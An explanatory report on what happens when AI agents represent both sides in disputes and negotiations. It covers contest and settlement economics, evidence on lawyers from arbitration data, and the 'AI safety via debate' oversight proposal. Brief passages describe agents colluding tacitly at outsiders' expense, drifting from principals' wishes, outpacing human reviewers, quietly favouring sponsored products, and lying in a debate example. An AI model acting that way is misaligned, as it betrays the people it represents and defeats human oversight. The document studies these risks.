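# AI agents representing opposing parties in disputes and negotiations

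## Who represents whom, and in what kinds of dispute

AI representation in disputes and negotiations is the use of artificial intelligence to argue or bargain for one party against another. It includes lawyers whose briefs began as chatbot drafts, retailers whose software haggles with suppliers, and policyholders who answer an insurer's refusal with an AI-written letter. In many of these cases only one side has such help. This report is about what happens when both sides do, which has begun to occur. Both sides of a Mississippi lawsuit relied on AI-written briefs, and in Project Deal, an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, AI agents traded goods for employees.

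### Models, agents and principals

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. An AI agent is a language model inside software that runs it in a loop: it plans a step, acts through a tool (a search, an email, a payment), observes the outcome and plans again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, do not count a system without this loop as an agent. Murray (2026), in *Real-Time AI Advocacy*, a law review article on litigation, makes much the same distinction, between responding to a prompt and pursuing an objective. For example, a model asked for a demand letter returns a letter and stops, while an agent with the objective of collecting the debt could search the correspondence for the contract, work out the sum, send the letter, read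 the reply and prepare a counter-offer.

A model alone may invent a court decision and cite it. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that look up the statute or case in a database before relying on it, which lowers that risk.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Principals have always worried that human representatives, such as lawyers, brokers and purchasing managers, would act against their wishes, usually out of self-interest. Software can do so without any motive. If it is instructed to settle quickly, it may agree to a price the principal would have refused, because nobody specified what price was acceptable. Reid and colleagues add that dismissal and personal liability don't deter an AI system as they do human representatives, so some identifiable person or organisation behind it has to be responsible. Here, "AI representative"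 means any AI system that argues or bargains for one principal, whether or not a human supervises it.

### A claim for $100,000

Suppose a contractor has rebuilt the roof of a client's warehouse and claims $100,000 for extra work, which the client says it never ordered. Each side has an AI system representing it. For simplicity, the contractor will recover either the whole sum or nothing, and both sides think the two outcomes are equally likely. Taking the case to a decision costs each side $20,000, which it cannot get back from the other. Here, "the judge" means whoever decides the case, whether a court, an arbitrator or an AI model.

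A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. The contractor's is worth $30,000, which is half of $100,000 less $20,000 in costs. The client expects to pay $70,000, which is the same half plus its own $20,000 in costs. Any settlement between those two figures leaves both better off than a fight. The surplus, which is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal, is $40,000, equal to the costs the two sides avoid. A settlement at $50,000 splits the surplus evenly, while one at $65,000 gives the contractor $35,000 of it and the client $5,000.

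Capability asymmetry is a difference in skill between the two AI representatives. The client's system might search several thousand emails and find the foreman's offer to do the extras free of charge, while the contractor's system misses the later email withdrawing it. Two parties who rent the same model can still be unequal, because its performance also depends on the software around it and the documents and tools it can use. Reid and colleagues count such differences among the conditions that favour sharp practice in bargaining, because the stronger agent can more easily find and exploit a flaw in the weaker one.

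In an arms race, each side raises its effort because the other does, with little change in the outcome. For example, a contractor submits twenty pages of argument, the client responds with forty, and each then adds an expert report, but their odds of winning are still even.

### How much the AI does alone

A party "represented by AI" may delegate a little or a lot. At the low end, a lawyer or buyer drafts with AI, then edits the text and sends it under their own name. Self-represented litigants, who go to court without a lawyer ("pro se" in the United States), also belong here, though they may file the draft unedited. In the middle, a supervised agent carries a matter through many steps, and a human approves the important ones, such as an offer or a filing. At the high end, the agent agrees to terms alone, within limits the principal set beforehand, such as settling a roof claim for no less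 than $45,000.

Supervised agents differ from those that act alone in how many points they must stop at for approval. The distinction is not sharp, because a manager who approves two hundred offers an hour supervises in name only. Reid and colleagues list agents outpacing their human reviewers as one of the ongoing risks of these systems.

At the end of 2026, AI's involvement in litigation commonly extends to drafting. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that use of AI among Texas attorneys rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that 83% of more than 700 lawyers used it. Law firms in a survey described by NY Daily Record (2026) used AI mainly for legal research (80%) and document review (74%), and less often for drafting briefs.

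If lawyers adopted AI tools independently of one another, a 62% rate of use among lawyers would put AI on both sides of about 38% of cases between two lawyers, and an 83% rate would put it on both sides of about 69%. These figures are rough because a lawyer who uses AI for research in one matter may not use it in the next. They suggest that AI on both sides is no longer rare, at least for drafting and research.

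Company legal departments have started to use AI for more than drafting. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright polled more than 400 general counsel and in-house litigation staff in the United States in September 2025 and found that more than six in ten were deploying customised generative and agentic AI (Bloomberg Law, *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks*, 2026). That figure includes drafting tools, so it doesn't show how many use agents. Systems that argue a whole case without a human are so far limited to research. The opposing courtroom agents that Liu and colleagues survey work in simulated trials and mediations.

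Arbitration, a private procedure in which the parties agree to be bound by a decision-maker outside the courts, was slower to change. In White & Case and QMUL's *International Arbitration Survey* (2025), 64% of respondents had used AI for research but 72% had never used it to draft submissions, though 66% expected to do so within five years. Later reports describe wider use. By February 2026, *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), from the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR), described AI as already in wide use among parties and their counsel. By the middle of the year, Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) called its use "ever more ubiquitous". Neither gives figures, and "use" most likely still means drafting and research.

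In procurement, some agents agree terms on their own. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers within set parameters, and freight operators including DHL and Ryder use HappyRobot's agents to negotiate carriers' rates by phone and email. Reid and colleagues note that the other side is still mostly human in both cases. Their account is based on conversations with a selection of firms in mid-2026, so it may miss less publicized deployments. They suggest that law lags behind because agents do best where a program can check the result at once, and only a qualified practitioner can check a legal argument. Prices are easier to verify, since a program can check whether they fall within a permitted range.

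In electricity markets and online advertising, software has placed bids without human approval for years, though most of it is not built on language models. In written tenders, where a firm submits a priced proposal for a building or a service contract, AI probably only helps with drafting, because the bid requires long documents and a signature. In insurance, more is known about how insurers use AI than about how claimants do. Allianz's Nemo system assesses, verifies and resolves simple claims within fixed procedures. Claimants who use AI to appeal against a refusal probably use a chatbot to help write a letter, but that is an inference from how people use such tools elsewhere, and reliable counts are hard to find.

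### Five settings compared

Because the settings differ, not every later finding applies to all of them. An experiment on persuading a judge has little bearing on a negotiation without a judge, and a model of price collusion fits a tender far better than a lawsuit.

| Setting | Who decides if the parties do not agree | Can both sides gain? | Who loses if the agents collude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | A court | Over the sum in dispute, no; by settling early, yes | The principals, if their representatives prolong the case; outsiders whom a settlement affects |
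| Arbitration | An arbitrator | As in litigation | The same people, with less chance that anyone notices |
| Two-party procurement talks | Nobody; either side can walk away | Yes, they divide a surplus | The principals, or the buyer's own customers |
| Competitive bidding | The buyer, in its own interest | Buyer and winner, yes; rival bidders, no | The buyer, and taxpayers if the buyer is a public body |
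| Insurance claim appeals | Usually the insurer's own reviewer first, then an outside reviewer or a court | Over the claim itself, no; by avoiding delay and cost, yes | Other policyholders, through higher premiums, or the claimant |

When a judge or arbitrator decides a dispute, skilled representatives help their side by persuading the decision-maker, who depends heavily on what the two sides choose to put forward. One interviewee told White & Case and QMUL that arbitrators "can only work with the evidence parties provide". In their survey, 39% of respondents named the limited power to look beyond the parties' submissions as a leading difficulty in disputes of public interest. In negotiations without a judge, representatives rely on offers, threats to leave and guesses about the other side's alternatives to a deal. Litigation and arbitration involve both persuasion and bargaining, because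 the parties can settle at any point before the decision and each bargains partly on what it expects the judge to decide.

The arbitrator may also be an AI. In November 2025 AAA-ICDR (2025) launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, much like the warehouse roof case. Both parties must opt in. They check the system's summary of their submissions, the system drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator revises it where necessary and authorises the award. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, cites projected savings of 20–35% in time and 30–50% in cost, which would matter most to small contractors. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found many lawyers reluctant to be the first to use it. Still, a single proceeding could now involve a contractor's AI, a client's AI and an AI that prepares the award.

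Collusion needs the most care because the word covers different wrongs in different settings. In a lawsuit, it would mean that two representatives serve themselves, or simply drift from their task, at their principals' expense, so the principals have every reason to look for it. In a tender, the principals are the rival bidders, and they profit from collusion. Reid and colleagues single this out as unusual among the failures they study because the organisation that deploys the agent tends to benefit, so its own safeguards cannot be relied on for protection.

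The hardest kind of collusion to detect is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep to terms that harm others without any agreement or message between them. For example, two petrol stations on the same road each learn that the other matches every price cut, and both stop cutting. A regulator who reads all their correspondence will find no evidence, because their only signals were their posted prices. Repeated dealings make this possible, so contractors whose agents bid against each other every month for a client's jobs have far more opportunity for it than the contractor and client with a single dispute over a roof.

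The settings also differ in secrecy, which affects how soon anyone would notice an agent behaving badly. Court files are largely open in many countries. In commercial arbitration, only 39% of White & Case and QMUL's survey respondents would publish awards even with names and details removed, and procurement talks between companies rarely leave a public record. Agents could therefore misbehave unnoticed for longest where they already have the most freedom to act.

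### Three risks and some hopes

The roof example raises two worries. The first is that the client may win, or settle for less, only because it can afford the better system, whatever the merits of the claim. The second is that if another forty pages cost almost nothing to produce, the two sides together may spend more money, or take up more of the judge's time, to reach the result they would have reached anyway. A third worry concerns many disputes at once. Opposing parties are likely to use the same few commercial models, and when near-copies of one system bargain or bid against each other week after week, they may settle into terms that somebody else pays for.

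AI agents could help resolve disputes in three ways. A contractor with a sound claim for $100,000 may drop it today because a lawyer costs too much. Cheaper representation could bring such claims forward, and the good ones might succeed. Agents might also reach more settlements. Both sides should prefer any settlement between $30,000 and $70,000 to a fight, yet people miss such deals out of anger, haste or bad guesses about each other. Finally, a judge might come closer to the truth by reading a competent case from each side than by reading one good case and one poor one.

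## Economic models of spending, settlement and unequal advocates

In the roof example, each side's cost of going to a decision was fixed at $20,000. Real parties choose how much to spend, partly by guessing what the other side will do. Economists have modelled that choice for decades, mostly with human lawyers in mind, and their models yield definite predictions about what happens when advocacy gets cheaper for one side or both.

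### A lawsuit as a contest

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend money or effort they can't recover to improve their chances of winning a prize. In *The theory of contests* (2007), Corchón credits the economist Gordon Tullock with the standard model and lists litigation, lobbying and war among its uses. Many early models of lawsuits treated the cost of a trial as fixed. In *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (1988), Katz set settlement aside to study how the parties behave at trial.

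In Tullock's model, a side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A page of argument can serve as the unit of effort, standing for any useful work, including research and evidence. If the contractor files e1 pages and the client e2, the contractor wins with probability e1/(e1 + e2), so 60 pages against 40 give it a 60% chance. Let V be the sum at stake, and let c1 and c2 be what a page costs the contractor and the client. The contractor chooses e1 to make this as large as possible:

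V·e1/(e1 + e2) − c1·e1

Another page is worth filing as long as it adds more to the expected award than it costs. The contractor therefore stops where V·e2/(e1 + e2)² = c1, and the client stops where V·e1/(e1 + e2)² = c2. Dividing one equation by the other gives c1·e1 = c2·e2, which means that both sides spend the same amount of money, even if one gets far more pages for it. Solving for the rest gives:

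- spending by each side = V·c1·c2/(c1 + c2)²
- contractor's chance of winning = c2/(c1 + c2)

At these levels neither side can do better by changing its own effort alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose both sides in the $100,000 roof claim pay $500 a page. Each files 50 pages, spends $25,000 and wins half the time. If AI halves the cost of a page for both, each files 100 pages but still spends $25,000 and wins half the time. This is an arms race in which neither side spends more, but the judge has to read 200 pages instead of 100.

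Suppose only the client gets the better system, so that a page costs the client $250 and the contractor $750. The client files 75 pages and the contractor 25, each spends $18,750, and the client wins 75% of the time. Both sides spend less than before because the contractor gets too little for its money to spend heavily, and the client doesn't need to.

Unequal capability also changes the settlement the contractor can get. With equal costs, the contractor expects to net $25,000 at trial and the client expects to pay $75,000, so an even split of the surplus gives a settlement of $50,000. With costs of 1 to 3, the contractor expects to net only $6,250 and the client expects to pay $43,750, so an even split gives $25,000. The contractor's settlement falls by half although its claim is as good as before, and because the case never reached a judge, the reason would not appear in any court record.

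If the contractor then rents a system as good as the client's, its chances return to 50%, but total spending rises from $37,500 to $50,000. In this model, making representation more equal therefore increases the total amount the two sides spend.

Inequality may not save money in practice. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues ran two-player Tullock contests in which the players differed in resources, ability or possible outcomes. Total effort was highest when abilities differed, because the weaker players responded aggressively. An AI representative might not react that way, but the principal who sets its budget could.

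### When the merits count

So far the judge has looked only at effort, which is unfair to judges. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed a formula in which the true degree of fault matters as well. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, state it in a form that, in the notation used here, gives the contractor's chance of winning as:

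F·e1^α / (F·e1^α + (1 − F)·e2^α)

F is the strength of the contractor's case, from 0 to 1. The exponent α is how sharply the judge reacts to effort, and it corresponds to persuadability. At α = 0 effort makes no difference, and at α = 1 with F = 0.5 the formula reduces to Tullock's. Solving the model as before gives the contractor's odds of winning as F/(1 − F) multiplied by (c2/c1)^α. If p is the contractor's resulting chance of winning, each side spends α·p·(1 − p)·V.

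| Roof claim for $100,000 | α | Contractor's chance | Each side spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even merits, equal costs | 1 | 50% | $25,000 |
| Even merits, client's pages cost a third as much | 1 | 25% | $18,750 |
| Merits 3 to 1 for the contractor, equal costs | 1 | 75% | $18,750 |
| Merits 3 to 1 for the contractor, client's pages cost a third as much | 1 | 50% | $25,000 |
| The same, with a judge who reacts less sharply | 0.5 | 63% | $11,600 |

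When costs are equal, the contractor's chance of winning equals the strength of its case. Corchón notes that this property holds in two-sided contests but not, in general, in those with three or more contenders. In the third row, the two sides spend $37,500 between them, and the contractor still wins 75% of the time, the same as if neither had filed anything. When costs are unequal, the side with lower costs can make up for a weaker case. In the fourth row, the client's threefold cost advantage exactly offsets a case that is three to one against it.

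The last row changes only the judge, lowering α to 0.5. The contractor recovers some of the benefit of its better case, and each side spends less than half as much. A judge who reacts more strongly to advocacy raises spending and increases the effect of unequal AI systems. Hirshleifer and Osborne evaluate outcomes by two standards, whether the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault and whether total costs are low, and find that both depend on how decisive effort is relative to fault. The theory cannot determine α, so only experiments can show how persuadable judges are when AI systems argue before them.

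Osório and Luppi object that in the older formula enough effort can overcome any case, whereas in court even unlimited argument may not win. In their version, part of each side's argument is unsound, and the opponent can use that part to support its own case. If four-fifths of each side's argument is sound, each side's chance of winning stays between 20% and 80%, and on the roof claim each spends $15,000 instead of $25,000. On this view, an AI representative that produces many weak pages would partly help the other side.

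Spending also depends on who pays the costs. In the roof example each side pays its own, as is usual in America. Under the English rule the loser pays both sides' costs, and Osório and Luppi find that effort in cases that reach trial is always higher than under the American rule. At even odds, a party expects to pay only half of each dollar it spends, and every dollar also raises the amount at stake. In Tullock's version with α = 1, the parties then never reach a point where they stop spending more. Courts under the English rule do hold trials, so the formula clearly leaves something out, but the incentive to spend more is real.

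### Why cheaper trials can mean fewer settlements

A party that expects to spend $25,000 at trial has a good reason to settle, and the reason weakens as trials get cheaper. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, applies the standard economic model of settlement to generative AI. As in the roof example, the parties can settle if the plaintiff's outside option is no higher than what the defendant expects a trial to cost it in total. That is the case if:

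(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × award ≤ the two sides' trial costs added together

The two sides often disagree about the plaintiff's chance of winning because each is optimistic about its own case. Suppose the contractor is suing the client for $100,000 and puts its chance of winning at 60%, while the client puts the contractor's chance at 40%. If a trial costs each side $15,000, the contractor will accept anything above $45,000 and the client will pay up to $55,000, so they can settle anywhere in that $10,000 range. If a trial costs each side $5,000, the contractor wants at least $55,000 and the client will offer at most $45,000. They go to trial and spend $10,000 between them on a case they would have settled if a trial had cost each side $15,000.

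This result depends on the total cost of a trial falling, which doesn't happen in the contest model. With the same beliefs and α = 1, each side in that model spends $24,000 at trial however cheap a page becomes, and at that cost they still settle. The contest model applies when parties put their savings into more work, so trials stay expensive and the threat of trial keeps producing settlements. If something limits the work, such as a cap on pages, trials become cheap and more disputes go to court.

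Thompson also argues that trials might not increase everywhere, because AI can help lawyers write more complete contracts, which leave fewer gaps to fight over. A better contract for the warehouse might have stated who could order extra work and at what price. Thompson expects this effect to matter most in fields such as commercial property and large infrastructure projects, where any gap can be expensive. He expects litigation to rise in accident claims between strangers, who have no contract to improve. More trials would have some benefit in his account, because the legal rules people challenge tend to be inefficient, and cheaper lawsuits would let people challenge them sooner.

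AI could also bring the parties' estimates closer together. Thompson mentions that AI might predict trial outcomes but doesn't include this in the model. If good forecasts moved the contractor's estimate to 52% and the client's to 48%, the gap would be worth $4,000, and the two would settle even if a trial cost each side only $5,000. Both parties would have to believe the forecast, and a system instructed to argue for one side may not be the best source of one.

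Someone may file a meritless claim expecting the defendant to pay a small settlement rather than bear the cost of defending it. This tactic works if filing costs less than defending. AI lowers both costs, and Thompson concludes that such claims will increase if the cost of filing falls faster than the cost of defending, and decrease if it falls more slowly.

### Lawyers and the prisoner's dilemma

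These models assume that both sides have advocates and describe how hard the advocates work. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), study whether the parties hire advocates at all. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

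Suppose a lawyer costs x and moves the expected award by a in the client's favour. If only one party hires a lawyer, that party gains a − x and the other loses a. If both hire, the two effects cancel and each side loses x. As long as a is larger than x, each side should hire a lawyer whatever the other does, so together they spend 2x and get the same expected award as they would have without lawyers.

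Ashenfelter and colleagues tested this on 814 wage disputes between New Jersey municipalities and their public safety workers, mainly police officers, from 1978 to 1995. Each side named a pay rise and the arbitrator had to pick one of the two offers. The researchers also report earlier figures from Pittsburgh, where a court sent arbitrators civil claims over matters such as debts and injuries.

| Who had a lawyer | New Jersey: employer's offer chosen | Pittsburgh: share of claim awarded to the plaintiff |
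|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 41% | 60% |
| Only the employer or plaintiff | 71% | 82% |
| Only the other side | 19% | 24% |
| Both sides | 45% | 65% |

In both places, having a lawyer made a large difference when the other side had none, but when both sides had lawyers the result was nearly the same as when neither did. In New Jersey, the fees were small compared with the stakes. Having a lawyer moved the expected award by more than two percentage points, and each point of pay was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer over time. A case cost the union about $5,000 and the employer up to $15,000. In Pittsburgh, a plaintiff kept 60% of the claim when neither side had a lawyer, but about 43% when both did, after paying the lawyer the customary third of the award.

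In New Jersey, both sides had lawyers in only 30% of cases in 1978, but by 1995 each side used one about 90% of the time. Lawyers did some good early on. Employers who hired one in the first six years made offers more than half a percentage point closer to the union's, but the effect disappeared after that.

The main weakness of the evidence is that nobody assigned the lawyers at random. If lawyers turn down weak cases, their clients will win more often for that reason. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this matters less in wage disputes, where a lawyer can always strengthen the case by talking the client into a more reasonable offer. They also cite a few randomised studies in other settings, which tend to find that counsel helps. The Pittsburgh figures are more vulnerable to this selection bias, because the facts of an unpaid debt or an injury are fixed before anyone calls a lawyer.

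AI lowers x, the cost of hiring help. If spending more on an advocate doesn't improve a party's award, the dilemma then arises in more disputes, including small ones in which a lawyer was never worth the fee, but less is wasted in each. Ashenfelter and colleagues also consider the case in which spending more does improve the award. A party then keeps spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar to its award, as in the contest model.

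Opposing parties can sometimes agree to limit spending on advocates. Some employers and unions use "expedited arbitration", which usually bars lawyers from certain grievances. Their ongoing relationship gives them reason to cooperate, and each side can see whether the other has brought a lawyer. A contractor and a client with a single dispute have less reason to cooperate, and neither could easily check whether the other had used AI. Tullock instead preferred the continental European style of trial, in which the judge leads the inquiry and the parties' advocates matter less.

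### The argument that AI won't make results cheaper

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It separates the inputs of legal work (lawyers' hours and software) from its outputs (briefs, motions, contracts) and from the outcomes clients want, such as a resolved dispute or a closed deal. AI makes outputs cheaper, but in a lawsuit the value of a brief depends on how it compares with the other side's, so if both sides produce more and better briefs, the same outcome takes more work. Lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to resist the extra work.

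In their account, rules on who may practise law are a second obstacle, and the limited time of judges and others who must read the work is a third. The third becomes the main obstacle if the arms race stops, because somebody still has to decide the case. They cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Court filing statistics are starting to provide evidence on this forecast.

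In the contest model, extra work helps a party by improving its own chances. Curl and colleagues argue that in a real lawsuit it can also help by making the case more expensive for the opponent. They quote a principle of litigation economics that "the party facing higher costs will settle on terms more favorable" to the other side. An AI representative that sends the contractor three hundred detailed questions may get the client a cheaper settlement even if no judge reads the answers.

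Their precedent is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. One side sends a request, and the other searches its own files at its own expense. The requesting side can therefore run up its opponent's costs by asking for too much, and the responding side can hide a damaging document among many others. When office files went digital, software made them faster to search, which should have lowered the cost, but there were also far more of them.

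Curl and colleagues think the second effect at least kept pace with the first. They report that discovery, when parties use it, makes up a third to a half of litigation costs. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that parties produced over a thousand pages for every page shown at trial.

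The evidence that digitisation caused the increase is thin, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that research on discovery is too limited for firm claims about cause. The company figures cover all litigation costs, so they could have risen because of larger lawsuits or higher hourly rates. The trade association represents lawyers whose clients would like less discovery. Nobody knows what the bill would have been with ten times the documents and no search software. The history does show that the cost of a legal task can fall sharply without a visible fall in the total bill.

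An American procedural rule might lead to the same result as the contest model even if both sides act in good faith. It requires discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, so when each document becomes cheaper to review, a judge can reasonably allow a request for more of them.

Curl and colleagues say the argument does not apply to work without an opponent, such as planning an estate, and applies less to negotiating a contract, where a good lawyer can create value for both sides. They still see some of the same pressure in contract negotiations. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016, although at least one scholar, John Coates, regards the growth as a useful response to new legal risks. The longer documents might also be better in court if they help judges reach the right answer. Curl and colleagues doubt that the benefit exceeds the cost, but they don't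 measure either.

### The case for cheaper bargaining and representation

The optimistic case begins with Ronald Coase's theorem, usually stated as the claim that people with clear rights will agree on an efficient arrangement, without a government or court imposing one, if bargaining costs little enough. In practice bargaining is expensive, because somebody has to find the other party, work out what each side wants, draft terms and check that people keep to them. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) argue in workshop slides on a "Coasean singularity" that many of these transaction costs are labour costs, and that advanced AI may lower them radically.

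Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents would create gains by making search, communication and contracting cheaper, and would make new kinds of market practical. Some of the gain would come from bargains that nobody attempts today. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) makes this case for individual artists and writers, who cannot realistically negotiate with every company that wants to train a model on their work. It suggests that if each side had an agent, even a single illustrator could license a few drawings at low cost.

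Agents could also find better terms in bargains that people already make. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) contrasts splitting a dollar, where one side's gain is the other's loss, with trading apples for oranges between people who like different fruit. Disputes about money often leave room for the second kind of trade. Suppose the warehouse client needs its roof inspected for the next five years and would pay any competent firm $30,000 for it, while the contractor could do the work for $15,000. A settlement that includes the inspection contract gives the two sides $15,000 more to divide than one in cash alone. Lawyers might not think to look for such a trade, whereas agents could go through hundreds of possible packages in an afternoon.

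In its strongest form, this argument also counters the concern about an arms race, because the parties may never file the extra pages if AI makes settlements easy to find.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) concludes that bargaining, including by AI agents on behalf of workers, could not stop companies from automating more jobs than is good for them collectively. Even if negotiation cost nothing, the paper argues, each company would still gain by breaking the agreement. The prisoner's dilemma over hiring lawyers has the same structure. But a two-party lawsuit is easier to resolve, because the contractor and client can sign a binding settlement and don't need to hold together a coalition of dozens of firms. The paper's argument applies more strongly where many rivals compete, as in a tender.

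Cheap settlement also does not remove the effects of unequal capability, because each side bargains from what it expects at trial. In the earlier example with costs of 1 to 3, the parties settled without spending anything at trial, and the contractor still got $25,000 instead of $50,000. Shahidi and colleagues add two further problems, congestion and prices that are harder to compare, and leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. A principal also cannot easily tell how good a deal its agent got. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, a summary of the work, points out that a consumer whose agent has haggled over a purchase cannot see whether the agent found the best offer or had a reason to favour sponsored products.

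The optimistic case is strongest for people who now have no representation. The clearest example comes from Curl and colleagues, despite their doubts about AI and legal costs. American debt collection lawsuits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. More than 70% of the defendants lose because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit and responding is not complicated. An adequate first reply would help these defendants far more than further redrafting would help a large company.

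The contest model supports this. In a $4,000 debt suit where the merits favour the defendant three to one, a defendant who files nothing loses the $4,000. If the defendant has an AI representative that costs the same as the creditor's, and α = 1, the defendant wins 75% of the time and expects to lose $1,750, including $750 spent on the case. Even if the creditor's system does three times as much work per dollar, the defendant wins half the time and expects to lose $3,000. Total spending is higher than when the defendant files nothing, but it shifts the outcome toward the merits. The Pittsburgh awards are consistent with this, although lawyers were not assigned to the parties. When the plaintiff had a lawyer, the average award was 82% of the claim against defendants without one and 65% against defendants with one. When the defendant had a lawyer, the average award was 24% of the claim for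 plaintiffs without one and 65% for plaintiffs with one.

If the debt is genuine, the same help may only add cost and delay, so the benefit is largest for defendants who have a good defense but now don't respond. Creditors will also use AI, and Curl and colleagues note that earlier technology already helped debt buyers file suits cheaply and in bulk. If only creditors used AI, more defendants with a good defense would fail to respond.

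The law partly determines whether such defendants can get this help. New York has a tick-box form for answering debt suits, but it includes terms such as "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and sued to establish that state rules against practising law without a licence could not stop them. A federal judge sided with Upsolve, but an appeals court set the order aside because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. Curl and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how such rules apply to AI tools, which may deter the organisations most likely to offer the tools to people who cannot pay.

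## Theory of when opposed advocates help a judge find the truth

The contest model treats argument as effort that pushes the judge toward one side, and leaves out what the judge learns from it. English and American courts rely on the parties to find and present the evidence, in the belief that a judge learns more from two partisans than from one neutral adviser. Economists have worked out when this is true of people, and computer scientists have done something similar for AI systems.

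### Interested parties and paid investigators

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts model a decision-maker who depends on information from people with a stake in the result. These people can withhold facts, but they can prove whatever they reveal and cannot forge evidence.

A shrewd judge may need only one such party. Suppose the roof dispute is only about what the extra work was worth, and the client has a surveyor's report that values it at $0, $50,000 or $100,000. A client with a $0 report will show it. If the client stays silent, the judge can infer that the figure is $50,000 or $100,000 and might award $75,000, so a client with a $50,000 report does better by showing it too. The judge can then take silence to mean that the figure is $100,000. This works only if the judge knows that the client has a report and which result the client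 wants.

Milgrom and Roberts show that even a judge who takes evidence at face value reaches the right decision if, whenever the judge leans towards a wrong one, at least one party would prefer the right one. Two parties fighting over a sum of money always meet this condition. The contractor has a reason to produce more evidence if the award is too low, and the client does if it is too high. But both must already know the relevant facts and be able to prove them at no cost. The condition fails where the parties want to hide the same thing; for example, neither may mention that the new roof breaches the fire code.

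In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole ask who will look for the evidence. In their model, searching is costly, nobody can observe how hard an investigator searched, and the investigator's pay can depend only on the judge's decision. Suppose the judge awards the contractor half its claim unless the evidence favours one side. There are two possible searches, one for evidence that helps the contractor and one for evidence that helps the client. Each takes $1,000 of work and succeeds 30% of the time.

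A single investigator who finds evidence for both sides leaves the judge at a half award, as does one who finds nothing because they did no work, so a bonus for half awards would reward idleness. If the bonus instead depends on the judge moving away from half, a successful second search can cancel the first and forfeit the bonus. With a success rate of q, one search earns the bonus with probability q, and two searches earn it with probability 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.3, the bonus must be about $8,300 to make the second search worthwhile, which means average pay of $3,500 for $2,000 of work. At q = 0.5 or above, no bonus can make the second search worthwhile.

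Using two advocates avoids the conflict. If each earns a bonus only when the judge decides for their side, a bonus of about $4,800 is enough, and their combined pay averages $2,000, the same as the cost of the work.

This argument for advocates is probably weaker when the investigator is an AI system, because the operator can log every search the system makes and doesn't have to offer it a bonus. But a judge who can't check a neutral system's conclusions still doesn't know whether to trust them.

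### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the winner. One system's gain is the other's loss, and developers would train both by having them debate many times.

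The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything else the judge can see, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Suppose the client falsely says that it never ordered the extra roof work. The contractor produces an order from the client's site manager. The client replies that the manager had no authority. The contractor then produces three earlier orders from the same manager that the client paid for, so any new excuse has to fit those facts too.

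Debates can also be short, because they follow only one line of argument. Suppose the contractor's system has inflated a total built from 1,024 timesheet entries. The contractor's system must give a subtotal for each half of the entries, and the client's system names the half it believes is wrong. The contractor's system then splits that half, and so on. After ten rounds one entry remains, and the judge checks it against one timesheet. Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to check a count of prime numbers that would be far too long for the judge to repeat.

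A judge is more likely to find the truth if the liar has to commit to a story at the start. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, the honest player won 89% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and 74% when it could change its answer during the game. Written pleadings, in which each party sets out its case early in a lawsuit, impose a similar commitment.

Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that can do only a moderate amount of work. If a single adviser gives this judge an answer with supporting proof, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check once found, like a completed sudoku. Each further exchange between two debaters lets the judge settle harder problems. With enough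 exchanges and perfect play on both sides, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and don't expect trained systems to reach that limit.

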